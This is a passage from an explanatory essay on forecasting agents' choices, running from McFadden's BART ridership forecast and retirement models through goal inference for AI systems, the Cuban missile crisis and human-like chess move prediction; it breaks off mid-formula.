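Transport planners at the time relied mainly on gravity models. These divide a city into zones and assume that travel between two zones increases with their size and decreases with the travel time between them. A planner can represent a wider road as a shorter travel time, but McFadden found it very hard to use such a model to make useful predictions about a new rail line.

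McFadden modelled the choices of individual travellers instead, using the logit formula. Each way of travelling has a payoff that depends on features such as cost, travel time and distance to the nearest stop. The researcher uses choices people already make to estimate how much each feature matters, and can then predict whether people will choose a new railway by treating it as a new combination of the same features.

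For example, suppose choices between cars and buses suggest that each minute of travel lowers the payoff by 0.05 and each dollar lowers it by 0.5. A 25-minute car trip that costs $2 has a payoff of −2.25, and a 55-minute bus trip that costs $1 has a payoff of −3.25. With a precision of 1, the formula predicts that 73% of trips will be by car and 27% by bus. If a new train will take 45 minutes and cost $2, its payoff will also be −3.25. The formula can then predict, before anyone has ridden the train, that 58% of trips will be by car and 21% each by bus and train.

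McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972 and 1973, and interviewed them again in 1975, when BART was running.

| | BART's share of work trips |
|---|---|
| Official forecast | about 15% |
| McFadden's forecast | 6.3% |
| Actual share in 1975 | 6.2% |

The official forecast did about as badly when measured in passengers. According to another article in Access Magazine (2016), BART expected 258,500 riders in 1975 and got 131,400.

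McFadden's forecast was close partly because of luck. He writes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". They overestimated how far people would walk to public transport, and so underestimated the importance of reaching BART by car or bus. They also overestimated how many people would use buses once BART was running.

The logit formula may have contributed to the error about buses. In the example above, it predicts that the train will take 21% of car passengers and 21% of bus passengers. If commuters think of a train as a faster bus, more of the train's passengers will come from buses, and the formula will overestimate how many people keep taking the bus. The same fault made the formula treat thirty identical pears as thirty different options.

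The official forecast was also easy to beat. McFadden says it combined a loose use of gravity models with some boosterism. Such overestimates were common. Transfers Magazine's *Scaling the Summit* describes a 1989 study in which Don Pickrell compared forecasts with actual ridership for ten federally funded rail projects. The forecasts were too high by an average of 65%.

One accurate forecast can't establish how reliable the method is, but this one is impressive because the team committed to a number for something nobody had observed, and an error as large as the official forecast's was clearly possible. McFadden cautions that people's perceptions strongly affect their choices, especially when the options are unfamiliar. He thinks forecasters can now do better by also asking people what they would choose in carefully designed hypothetical situations.

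### A temporary offer to retire early

*Three Models of Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1990) tested three models by comparing how well they predicted who would accept a firm's offer of a temporary early retirement plan. The employees had not expected the offer, as Lumsdaine and colleagues explain in a later chapter, so they could not have planned their earlier decisions around it.

The simplest model is a probit, a standard statistical formula that relates the chance of retiring to an employee's circumstances. The other two assume that employees choose the best time to retire. In the option value model, an employee compares the value of retiring now with the expected value of retiring at each later date, and keeps working if any later date is better.

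Suppose an employee values retiring now at $300,000 and retiring at the best later date at $320,000, so she keeps working. If the firm offers an extra $30,000 to anyone who leaves this year, retiring now is worth $330,000 and she should accept. A colleague who values retiring now at $250,000 should stay. The predictor can work this out even if the firm has never made such an offer.

The third model, dynamic programming, also takes into account that the employee can change her mind next year. Suppose retiring now is worth 100 to her and retiring in a year is worth 95. Working beyond next year is worth 115 if her job has improved by then and 75 if it has got worse, and both are equally likely. If she compares fixed dates, both later options are worth 95 on average, so she retires now. But if she waits to see what happens to her job, she gets 115 if it improves and can retire for 95 if it gets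 worse. That is worth 105 on average, so she should keep working.

The option value and dynamic programming models matched employees' behaviour considerably better than the probit did. But dynamic programming did no better than option value, even though it represents optimisation more exactly. *Pension Plan Provisions and Retirement* (Lumsdaine, Stock and Wise, 1992) again found that the two models gave very similar results, and both predicted the effect of a special retirement offer rather well.

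Perhaps employees use the simpler rule, or perhaps the two rules seldom lead to different choices under actual pensions. Either way, assuming that employees compare the value of leaving now with the value of leaving later improved predictions a lot, and assuming that they also calculate the value of waiting to see what happens did not improve them further.

### Moving a model to new people and new lotteries

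To measure how well models generally predict choices in new situations, researchers need data from many situations. Wu (2026), in *Computational Methods in Economics*, presents the latest version of a study with Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg, Lihua Lei and Annie Liang that does this for lotteries. They collected certainty equivalents from 44 groups of people in 14 earlier papers. They compared expected utility and prospect theory with two general-purpose machine-learning methods: a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, and a form of regression that relies mostly on similar lotteries.

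When the researchers fitted the models to some of a group's answers and tested them on others from the same group, both machine-learning methods beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The differences were small. Prospect theory's error averaged 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's averaged 1.21 times.

Next, the researchers fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another, which can be done in 44 × 43 = 1,892 ways with 44 groups. For each model, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the prediction errors. If a new group comes from the same general population of groups, the model's error on it has at least an 86% chance of falling in that range. The top of the range was roughly twice as high for the machine-learning methods as for the economic models. The ranges overlapped, so the economic models were not always more accurate,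 but the random forest's error was sometimes much higher than prospect theory's and rarely much lower.

The economic models' advantage came mainly from predicting answers about new lotteries, and they had little advantage when only the people were new. The researchers tested whether the flexible methods were overfitting, or learning quirks of one group that don't apply to others, with data from 30 countries where people had valued almost exactly the same lotteries. When models trained on one country predicted another, the errors were practically the same for all the methods. When the researchers regrouped the data by lottery, so that each model had to learn from one lottery and predict another, the economic models did much better.

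In an example from Wu, a person values a 50% chance of $10 at $3. A utility function of z^0.576, where z is the prize, fits this valuation, and so does a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. If someone else values the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. Now suppose a lottery pays $20 with a 10% chance and $10 otherwise, and someone values it at $11. Expected utility predicts just under $11, but the tree still predicts $3, even though the lottery pays at least $10.

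The results for the 44 groups fit this explanation. In three groups, every lottery had the same prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the models learned from one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times prospect theory's. In all other cases, it was about 1.4 times prospect theory's.

Training on more situations can reduce the gap for machine learning. The economic models' lead was smaller when the researchers fitted the models to three groups instead of one. The two methods in the study started with no information about people or lotteries, so the results may not apply to language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about both.

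A predictor can also combine the two approaches. In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network first on artificial data from an economic model and then on real data. The network predicted the prices of financial options substantially better than both the economic model and networks trained on real data alone. The gains were especially large when data were scarce or markets were unstable.

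Liang calls this ability to work in new settings portability, and treats it as a third measure of a model alongside completeness and restrictiveness. She cites similar evidence from programmes that pay families who meet certain conditions, where structural economic models gave better policy advice for new places than machine learning did. She adds that researchers don't yet know how widely the result holds.

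The 86% figure also doesn't apply to a forecast like McFadden's. An earlier version of the study, *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2022), points out that data from a city before and after a new railway are unlikely to meet the method's assumptions. Researchers would need before-and-after data from many comparable cases to put a similar range on such a forecast.

### Why a perfect optimiser can still be unpredictable

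Predicting people's choices in new lotteries from their choices in earlier ones is unusually easy, because experimenters tell them the odds. In most situations, the predictor also has to know what the agent believes about how the world works. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that not knowing these beliefs can make even a perfect optimiser unpredictable.

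Their main result generously assumes that the predictor knows the agent's objective and that the agent always chooses the best act given its beliefs. It also assumes that the agent is "grounded", meaning that it has correct beliefs about the effects of every act in the original environment, and that the predictor has seen those effects. Then something in the environment changes. The predictor doesn't know the agent's internal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what. Several models may fit everything that happened before the change but imply different best acts after it.

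The predictor can rule out an act in the new situation if the act is not the best one under any internal model that fits the agent's past choices. The agent is weakly predictable in that situation if the predictor can rule out at least one act, and strongly predictable if the predictor can rule out all but one. When there are only two acts, the two definitions are equivalent.

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the problem with an AI system that chooses treatments for a disease. The treatments can be called A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, but nobody can see which type a patient is. Before the change, the treatments have these effects:

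| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level X | No | Yes |
| 2 | Other | No | Yes |
| 3 | Other | Yes | No |
| 4 | Level X | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Other | No | No |

Treatment A works for 40% of patients and treatment B for 60%, so the system prescribes B. Suppose it then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to level X. Types 1 and 4 were already at that level, so nothing changes for them. But the records don't show how types 2, 3 and 5 would respond to either treatment at level X.

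The system might believe that, at level X, B works for everyone except type 2 and A works only for type 4. B would then have a success rate of 80% and A 20%, so the system would still prescribe B. Or it might believe that A works for everyone except type 1 and B works only for types 1 and 4. A would then have a success rate of 80% and B 40%, so the system would switch to A. Both models fit the old records exactly. The predictor could not have found out which model the system uses by watching it treat the original patients, however long they watched.

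### What the predictor can rule out

The theorem's condition compares the worst case for one act with the best case for another. To try to rule out A, the predictor assumes that B fails for every patient the records don't cover, and that A works for all of them. If B still does better, the system cannot prefer A under any model that fits the past. Otherwise, A is at least as good as B under some such model.

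In the example, B works for at least types 1 and 4, who make up 40% of patients. A fails for type 1 but could work for the other 80%, so the predictor can't rule out A. It can't rule out B either, because A might work for only 20% and B for 100%.

Among patients at level X, B works for all and A works for half. With these success rates, the predictor could rule out A if more than two thirds of patients had been at level X before the change. For example, if 75% had been, B would work for at least 75% of patients, while A could work for at most 37.5% + 25% = 62.5%. If no more than half had been at level X, the predictor could not rule out either treatment, even if A had worked for no patient at that level. Past behaviour is less useful for predicting what an agent will do in a new condition if the agent has rarely met that condition before.

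The predictor can sometimes rule out more acts after seeing the agent in several environments, or by knowing which causes affect the outcome. But if the agent hears that something about blood pressure has changed but not what, the predictor can't rule out any acts. If the agent optimises only roughly or has slightly wrong beliefs about the original environment, the predictor needs a larger difference between the acts to rule one out.

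This standard is strict because an act remains possible if even one consistent model recommends it, however strange. A predictor willing to use probabilities can do better. If the predictor treats each unknown response in the medical example as a fair coin toss, B has a 66% chance of being the better treatment in the system's model, a 23% chance of being equally good, and an 11% chance of being worse. It is therefore reasonable to forecast that the system will prescribe B, but this forecast is too uncertain to rely on if a switch to A could harm someone.

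The expected utility model in the lottery study made useful forecasts because it was based on the assumption that a single formula connects people's answers about different lotteries. Bellot and colleagues show that a predictor needs an assumption like this, because records of what happened under old conditions can't by themselves establish how an agent thinks the world will work under new ones.

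### Whether AI systems act as their goals suggest

Their main result assumes that the AI system optimises. Researchers have also tried to measure how far real systems do.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues use Dennett's idea to measure how goal-directed a system is. They suppose that the system has a particular goal, predict its choices with a version of logit choice, and measure how much better these predictions are than ones that assume it chooses at random. The earlier chess player who optimises half the time would score 1.66 bits, one who always made the best move 5.13, and one who moved at random zero.

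A low score can mean that the system doesn't pursue the goal or that it lacks the ability to achieve it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, tries to separate these explanations. The researchers gave language models tasks that required gathering information, thinking and carrying out a plan. They tested the necessary skills separately and used the results to estimate how well each model would do on the whole task if it fully used those skills.

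Most of the models did worse than this. For example, a model might measure an object carefully when that is its only instruction, but take just one quick measurement when it needs the result for a larger task. Encouraging the models to try harder had only a moderate effect. So a predictor who knew both a model's goal and its abilities would usually have overestimated its performance. But each model's shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, so a predictor could use the model's results on some tasks to correct the forecast for others. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use their abilities more fully.

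## When the predictor has the agent's goals wrong

The researchers who tested the language models knew what each model was supposed to achieve because they had set the tasks. A predictor usually has to guess what the agent wants. If the guess is slightly wrong, a predictor who assumes the agent acts optimally can confidently forecast the wrong action.

Suppose an agent cares about money and reputation. Act A scores 10 on money and 0 on reputation, and act B scores 6 on each. If she gives the two equal weight, A is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to her and B is worth 6, so she chooses B. A predictor who thinks she gives money a weight of 0.8 and reputation 0.2 will calculate that A is worth 8 to her and B is worth 6, and will expect her to choose A.

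This predictor knows what she cares about and is right that she optimises. Only the weights are wrong, but they make B look clearly worse than the other act. The two acts are equally good when money has a weight of 0.6, so the forecast is correct as long as the predictor's estimate falls on the same side of 0.6 as the true weight. Mistaking 0.58 for 0.62 would change the forecast, while the larger error of mistaking 0.5 for 0.58 would not.

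The available acts matter too. If she could also choose an act that scores 9 on both money and reputation, it would be best for any weight on money below 0.9, and the predictor would have been right despite the misreading. A predictor who is unsure of the agent's goals can therefore vary the weights and check whether the forecast changes. In the original case, a predictor who thought every weight between 0.5 and 0.8 was equally likely would still have expected A, but would have given B a one-in-three chance.

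### Why skill makes a misreading worse

A skilled agent is easier to predict than an unskilled one if the predictor knows the agent's goal, and harder if the predictor has the goal wrong. In the earlier model with 35 acts, one of them optimal, an agent who optimises with probability q chooses any given suboptimal act only by accident, with probability (1 − q)/35.

| Chance that the agent optimises (q) | Hit rate if the predictor names the best act | Hit rate if the predictor names a wrong act |
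|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 90.3% | 0.3% |

A predictor that is wrong about the agent's goal does worse than blind guessing, which is right 2.9% of the time, and the gap grows as the agent improves.

The predictor can also discover the mistake sooner when the agent is skilled. Suppose the predictor is 80% sure that the agent's goal makes A the best of the 35 acts, and thinks there is a 20% chance that it makes B the best. The agent then chooses B. If she optimises half the time, B was 36 times as likely under the second goal as under the first, and the predictor should now be 90% sure of the second. If she optimises nine times in ten, B was 316 times as likely, and the predictor should be about 99% sure. But this only helps a predictor who had considered the second goal and has another choice to forecast, and governments often have to predict a decision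 that a rival will make only once.

### Mirror imaging

Predictors often misread an agent's goals because they fill gaps in their knowledge with their own aims and outlook. Intelligence analysts call this mirror imaging. Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) gives an example from 1977, when US agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. Many analysts, especially those who knew little about the country, tended to dismiss the evidence because South Africa had no enemy against whom a nuclear weapon would be much use. Heuer argues that a forecast should depend on how a country sees its own interests, and that how those interests look from Washington is usually irrelevant.

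India's nuclear test in 1998 also surprised the US. Analysts had assumed the new Indian government would not risk American sanctions. They may have been right that it disliked sanctions, but they overestimated how much this mattered to it compared with its other goals.

Heuer describes Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five failures to foresee a surprise attack. Whenever reports of enemy preparations conflicted with what analysts assumed about the enemy's strategy, the analysts kept their assumptions. Since Ben-Zvi chose only failures, the study can't show how often such assumptions are correct.

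When an analyst can't find out how the other side thinks, Heuer accepts that mirror imaging may be the only option, but advises against putting much confidence in the result. He also suggests imagining that an unexpected event has already happened and working backwards to explain it. A plausible explanation may reveal a goal the analyst had overlooked, though it doesn't make the event likely.

### The missiles in Cuba

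In 1962 the Soviet Union sharply increased its shipments of military supplies to Cuba, where Fidel Castro's communist government had defeated an American-backed invasion the year before. US intelligence agencies gave their judgment of the supplies' purpose on 19 September in the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962).

The analysts followed much the same steps as Dennett's procedure. They concluded that the Soviet leaders valued Cuba mainly for political reasons, wanted to protect Castro from an American attempt to overthrow him, and knew that an offensive base might provoke the US to intervene. Air and coastal defences would therefore serve the Soviet goal, and nuclear missiles might defeat it. They recognised that medium-range missiles in Cuba would bring a considerable military advantage, but thought that a submarine base was more likely, and that either would be out of keeping with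 Soviet policy. They had also called Soviet bases in the Caribbean unlikely in an estimate from January 1962, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* quotes.

In fact, the Soviet leaders had decided months earlier to send missiles. A few senior officials carried all the messages by hand and called the operation Anadyr, after a town in north-eastern Siberia, to suggest an exercise in the far north (Heitchue, 2022). The CIA circulated its first credible report of possible missiles on 21 September, two days after the estimate (Keeley, 2022, *HUMINT Reports Raised Suspicions about Soviet Missiles in Cuba*). On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the launch sites. President Kennedy declared a naval blockade, and by 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had backed down.

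Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that it was wrong but defended the reasoning. He explained that when analysts forecast what a foreign leader will do, they assume that the leader is in his right mind, has to discuss the decision with advisers, understands his country's interests and is well informed. Kent said that such forecasts had been right in hundreds of cases, but this one failed "because we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He saw the outcome as a partial vindication, since the US had reacted as the analysts thought it would. He suggested that Khrushchev had seen American setbacks in Cuba, Berlin and Laos as signs of weakness.

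Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, was not persuaded by Kent's article. He thought the analysts had imagined a Western decision-maker who spoke Russian. They assumed that the Soviet leaders understood how angry Americans were about Castro, and Smith found no sign in the article that anyone had questioned this. According to Smith, Khrushchev expected that the US would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Kent said that his analysts had considered missiles, but acknowledged that they had not argued that the Soviet leaders might see them as a stronger way to deter an invasion. The error was not inevitable, since John McCone, the director of the CIA, had said in August that he expected the Soviet Union to take the risk.

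A predictor can misread an agent by exaggerating the differences between them, as well as by overlooking them. Some critics told Kent that his analysts should have tried to see the world through Soviet eyes. He replied that they always tried to, and that such attempts can also fail. One intelligence service had recruited former communists into a group meant to imitate the Soviet leadership. The members were soon producing perfect Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, which Kent thought no real Soviet leader would have taken seriously.

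### Wrong goals, wrong beliefs or a blunder

The decision to send the missiles doesn't by itself show what the analysts got wrong. Suppose Khrushchev valued sending no missiles at 0, sending them successfully at 10, and having to remove them at −20. If he thought he had a one-in-three chance of success, sending them had an expected utility of 10/3 − 40/3 = −10, so he should have kept them at home. The table shows three ways to explain why he sent them.

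| Explanation | Value of success | Chance of success, in his view | Expected utility of sending missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wanted the missiles in Cuba more than the analysts thought | 50 | 1/3 | +3.3 |
| He was more confident than they thought | 10 | 80% | +4 |
| He blundered | 10 | 1/3 | −10 |

He may also have thought that Cuba was in danger without the missiles. If he saw a 60% chance of an invasion, which he valued at −20, then sending no missiles had an expected value of −12, and sending them was the better choice even with the original odds and values.

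To choose between these explanations, we need to know what he would have done with better information. Accurate news about American resolve would have stopped him if the analysts were wrong about his beliefs, but not if they were wrong about his goals. If he blundered, he already had good reason to think that sending the missiles was the worse act, and sent them anyway.

The analysts seem to have been about right on Khrushchev's main goal. Smith cites the historian John Lewis Gaddis, who argues that Khrushchev was very worried about losing Cuba to an American invasion and that the missiles' strategic value was probably a secondary motive. In Gaddis's account, Khrushchev saw the US as aggressive, which counts against Kent's guess about weakness.

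There is better evidence that his beliefs were wrong and that he formed them carelessly. According to *Image of the Enemy*, a CIA review of a book about how states assess their opponents, he relied on his own reading of the situation and didn't consult his intelligence service until the crisis had begun. *Blundering on the Brink* (Radchenko and Zubok, 2023), which draws on Soviet documents that Russia declassified in 2022, calls the operation "a remarkably poorly thought-through gamble" in a passage quoted by the Wilson Center.

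His retreat also suggests that he had misjudged the American response, though someone who knowingly took a bad bet might have retreated too. In return he got Kennedy's public promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey, according to the excerpt of Radchenko and Zubok's article on the history website Bunk. These concessions were close to what the analysts thought he wanted, but that doesn't show he had planned to get them.

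Kent therefore seems to have been right that Khrushchev made a mistake, and Smith seems to have been right that the analysts overestimated how much Khrushchev knew. Still, one wrong forecast is weak evidence that their method was bad. If they had put the chance of missiles at 10%, they should have expected about one such forecast in ten to be wrong. Kent argued that listing every possibility would be useless to policymakers, and that always predicting the worst would make them stop listening. But the analysts could have kept their forecast and added that it depended on Khrushchev expecting a strong American reaction. Smith thinks that stating this assumption might even have led the US to tell the Soviet leaders plainly how it felt about Castro.

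### Working out goals from behaviour

When an agent makes many choices, a predictor can use the earlier ones to work out its goals. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system is given a reward function, which scores what happens, and learns behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that explains observed behaviour. The Google researchers used it to estimate what drivers want from a route.

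For example, in the choice between money and reputation, if the agent optimises and chooses B, her weight on money is at most 0.6. If she then prefers an act that scores 10 on money and 0 on reputation to one that scores 3 on each, her weight on money is at least 0.3. The predictor who began with 0.8 now knows that the weight is between 0.3 and 0.6, and can narrow the range by observing more choices.

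Most researchers allow for mistakes by assuming logit choice. Suppose she faces the choice between A and B many times and picks B 73% of the time. If her precision is 1, B must be worth one point more to her than A. That difference is 6 − 10w, where w is her weight on money, so w is 0.5. The predictor learns more from her mistakes than it would have from perfect choices, because an agent who always picked B could have any weight below 0.6.

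If her precision is 2, the same 73% implies a gap of half a point, and w is 0.55. The predictor can tell these cases apart from the other choice, where she would take the 10 points of money 88% of the time in the first case and 99% in the second. But this works only if her mistakes follow the logit formula.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle what an agent wants

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a predictor can infer without assuming anything about the agent's mistakes. They describe an agent as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skills and biases. If π is what the agent does in every possible situation, the task is to find a pair for which

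p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that the predictor already knows π perfectly, so more observations can't help. Many pairs still fit. If an agent chooses B over A, for example, any of these could be true:

- She values money and reputation equally and chooses the best act.
- She dislikes money and reputation equally and chooses the worst act by her own standards.
- She wants nothing and chooses B out of habit.
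- Her only goal is to do exactly what she does, and she always succeeds.

The last explanation is the familiar one that makes any behaviour optimal. The others show that the problem gets worse when the agent may be irrational, because any goal, paired with a suitable planner, can then explain any behaviour.

Preferring the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out wrong explanations of an agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann treat each explanation as a pair, made up of the agent's goals and its way of choosing actions, and measure the pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the agent's behavior, π, contains enough information to produce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The explanation that the agent wants nothing and does π needs only that program and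 a line or two more, so it is among the simplest even though it is silly. The explanation that the agent has the opposite goals and always chooses the worst action is about as simple as the sensible one, because turning one into the other takes only two changes of sign.

The sensible explanation is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it occurs. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible explanation of their choices would have to separate their tastes from the effect of the digits. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Their proof about the silly explanations also assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone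 could design one in which the sensible explanation was a single symbol.

They give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds one particular pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Calling is her best action in both cases, even though her goals are exact opposites.

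The stories lead to different forecasts for other hands. If Alice has strong cards and Bob seems nervous, the predictor should expect her to call if she wants money and fold if she wants Bob to win. The predictor could also watch what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would normally show which story is right, but point out that people already assume a great deal when they interpret each other's behaviour. Even if Alice calls only when she will win, she might want to lose and always choose the wrong act.

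### Replies to the result

One could resist this conclusion by measuring simplicity differently. A predictor could penalise programs that take a long time to run, but Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that the silly explanations still do well. A predictor could instead require the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This rules out the explanation that the agent wants nothing, but not the explanation that she wants nothing in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants to do exactly what she does.

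Another idea is to treat biases as the best use of limited time and brainpower, perhaps in the conditions in which people evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. They also object that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as what evolution selects for, when the two differ.

A more promising approach is to accept that the predictor has to assume something about the agent's goals or rationality. Armstrong and Mindermann recommend this themselves, and call such assumptions normative. They observe that people often agree about what somebody wants and when that person is being irrational, and infer that people must share many of these assumptions. Dennett's default rules, such as that agents want food and freedom from pain, also supply such assumptions.

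The result is also less serious for someone who only wants to predict. An agent who likes money and chooses the best act behaves the same way as one who dislikes money and chooses the worst, so confusing them never makes a prediction wrong. The confusion matters much more to someone who wants to help the agent, because the first would welcome a gift of money and the second would be worse off by her own standards. Armstrong and Mindermann were mainly concerned with AI systems that learn people's goals to serve them.

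A predictor is more likely to get an agent's goals wrong if it learns from a limited record and has the wrong idea of how the agent makes mistakes. Suppose a chess player who looks only two moves ahead takes a pawn and misses a plan that would have won a queen in five moves. If the predictor assumes she saw the plan, she will seem to prefer pawns to queens. The predictor may then wrongly expect her to ignore a queen she can take immediately.

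### How far a wrong model distorts the goal

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan measured this problem with simulated agents. In one example, an agent has one reward nearby and another further away, but it looks at most four steps ahead, so it considers only the nearer one. Someone who assumes logit choice will wrongly infer that the further reward can't be much better. Across their simulations, using the wrong model of the agent's irrationality harmed inference of the agent's goals far more than the irrationality itself did. An agent with a known bias can even reveal its goals better than a perfect optimiser does.

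No model of a person will be exactly right, so a predictor needs to know whether a nearly correct one is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that when the agent can vary its acts continuously, a model that is almost perfect in every situation can still lead the predictor to infer a very wrong goal. Their proof uses an agent who matches the model except for an odd tendency towards exactly the acts that the predictor observed. They consider this case too contrived to be likely in practice.

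They then proved that more ordinary errors have limited effects. Let θ be the numbers that describe the agent's true goal, such as the weight on money, and let θ̂ be the predictor's estimate. Under certain assumptions,

average of (θ̂ − θ)² ≤ (2/c) × D.

Here D measures how far the model's choice probabilities differ from the agent's real ones (their Kullback–Leibler divergence), averaged over the situations the agent meets. c is larger when the probability of each act depends more sharply on the goal. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error in the weight is at most 0.2. An error of that size could still turn a true weight of 0.5 into 0.7 and change the forecast from B to A. Reducing D to 0.005 lowers the limit to 0.1.

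The main assumption is roughly that if an act becomes less attractive as a goal gains weight, it doesn't become more attractive again as the weight rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because she starts to like chocolate even more. Hong and colleagues found that this assumption can fail even in a simple navigation problem. They also assume that a predictor with the right model could identify the goal uniquely, which sets aside the problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

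Hong and colleagues tested the idea with a video game in which people tried to land a spacecraft on a pad, and a computer had to infer the pad's position from how they flew. The ten players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a computer that assumed skilled flying could easily mistake where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the computer's model of the players more accurate, its estimate of the pad's position improved, and small errors in the model never led to terrible estimates.

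However, the researchers improved the model by mixing in a copy of the players' own behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a partly correct model of people's mistakes is useful, but it does not show how to get one when their goal is unknown. In a 2019 study that Hong and colleagues cite, Rohin Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour in several similar tasks. They concluded that this was difficult without some prior knowledge of the biases.

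## When the agent is weaker or stronger than the predictor

A predictor who knows exactly what an agent wants can still predict the wrong action if one of them is much better at finding the best action. A weaker agent may miss the good action that the predictor expects it to take, and a stronger agent may choose a better action that the predictor didn't think of.

Chess offers evidence on both cases. The players' goal is clear. Chess programs, called engines, are so much stronger than people that an engine's first choice is usually close to the best move. Players have Elo ratings, which measure their skill by their results. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Cognitive Modeling at Chess*, puts an adult beginner at about 600 and a master at 2200 or more. Magnus Carlsen was then the only person above 2800, and the engine Stockfish 16 had a rating of 3544.

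### How often people play the engine's move

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared chess engines' choices with people's moves on the website Lichess. They sorted the players into nine groups, rated from 1100 to 1900, and used about 500,000 positions for each group. They left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves by players with less than 30 seconds left.

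Stockfish's first choice matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on the players' ratings and on how far ahead the engine searched. Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself, reached 46%. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then trained a similar program, Maia, to predict the next human move instead of finding the best one, using 12 million human games for each rating group.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) present a later version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They tested it on a different set of 884,049 positions, where the original Maia scored 51.6%.

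| Predictor | What it names | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Any of 35 legal moves | 2.9% |
| Stockfish | The best move it finds | 33–41% |
| Leela, strongest version | The best move it finds | up to 46% |
| Maia | The likeliest human move | up to 53% |
| Maia-3 | The likeliest human move | 57% |

Assuming that people play the best move is wrong more often than right, but it is far better than guessing. For players rated near 1900, Stockfish's choice matched the player's move 41.1% of the time, and the best version of Maia's did so 52.9% of the time. Assuming the best move therefore achieved about three quarters of Maia's improvement over random guessing.

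Each version of Maia was most accurate at predicting players near the skill level it was trained on. Every version of Stockfish tested, including the weakest, predicted strong players better than weak ones. Tournament games show the same trend. Regan and Haworth's *Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (2011) found that players rated near 1900 chose the engine's top move 45.0% of the time, while players rated near 2700 chose it 56.3% of the time. Regan's course notes, *CSE702 Week 2+*, report about 65% agreement with a newer engine for the top group at the 2024 Chess Olympiad.

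A perfect player would not reach 100% on this test, because many positions have several equally good moves. Regan reports in *Should These Quantities Be Linear?* (2023) that even the top engines agree on the first move only 75–80% of the time.

Records of a particular player's games can improve the forecast further. According to *Matilda* (2026), adjusting Maia to one person's style raised its accuracy by four or five percentage points, but required at least 5,000 of that person's games. With about 1,000 games, unadjusted Maia was often better. A newer method needs only about 20 games from the player.

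### Why a stronger engine can predict a weak player worse

Suppose a player can capture a pawn or make a quiet move. The capture wins the pawn at once but loses a knight a few moves later.

| Move | Value when looking two half-moves ahead | Value when looking six half-moves ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Capture the pawn | +1 | −2 |
| Quiet move | 0 | 0 |

An engine that searches six half-moves ahead will predict the quiet move. But if the player looks only two half-moves ahead, she will take the pawn, as a weaker engine would have predicted.

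A stronger engine is sometimes a better predictor, though. In McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's tests, the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted people best at almost every rating. But the version that searched five half-moves ahead did worse than the one that searched only one, with 35.4% accuracy against 39.1% for players rated near 1900. Letting Maia search ahead before choosing also lowered its accuracy, by 5 to 10 percentage points, although engines of its type rely heavily on search to play well.

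A deeper search probably improves the forecast by rejecting moves that lose a piece immediately, which most people also avoid. But it probably also makes the forecast worse when it finds moves whose advantages appear only much later, because weak players miss them.

Limiting an engine's search makes it weaker but doesn't make its mistakes humanlike. Regan describes a 2012 test in which Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, could distinguish five games by human masters from five by engines weakened to the same level.

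### Predicting moves from their values and the player's skill

Regan and Haworth tried to predict human moves without training a program on the details of chess. Their model uses only an engine's values for the available moves and two numbers that describe the player's skill. If the engine's first choice has probability p₀, a move worth δ pawns less has probability

p = p₀^exp((δ/s)^c),

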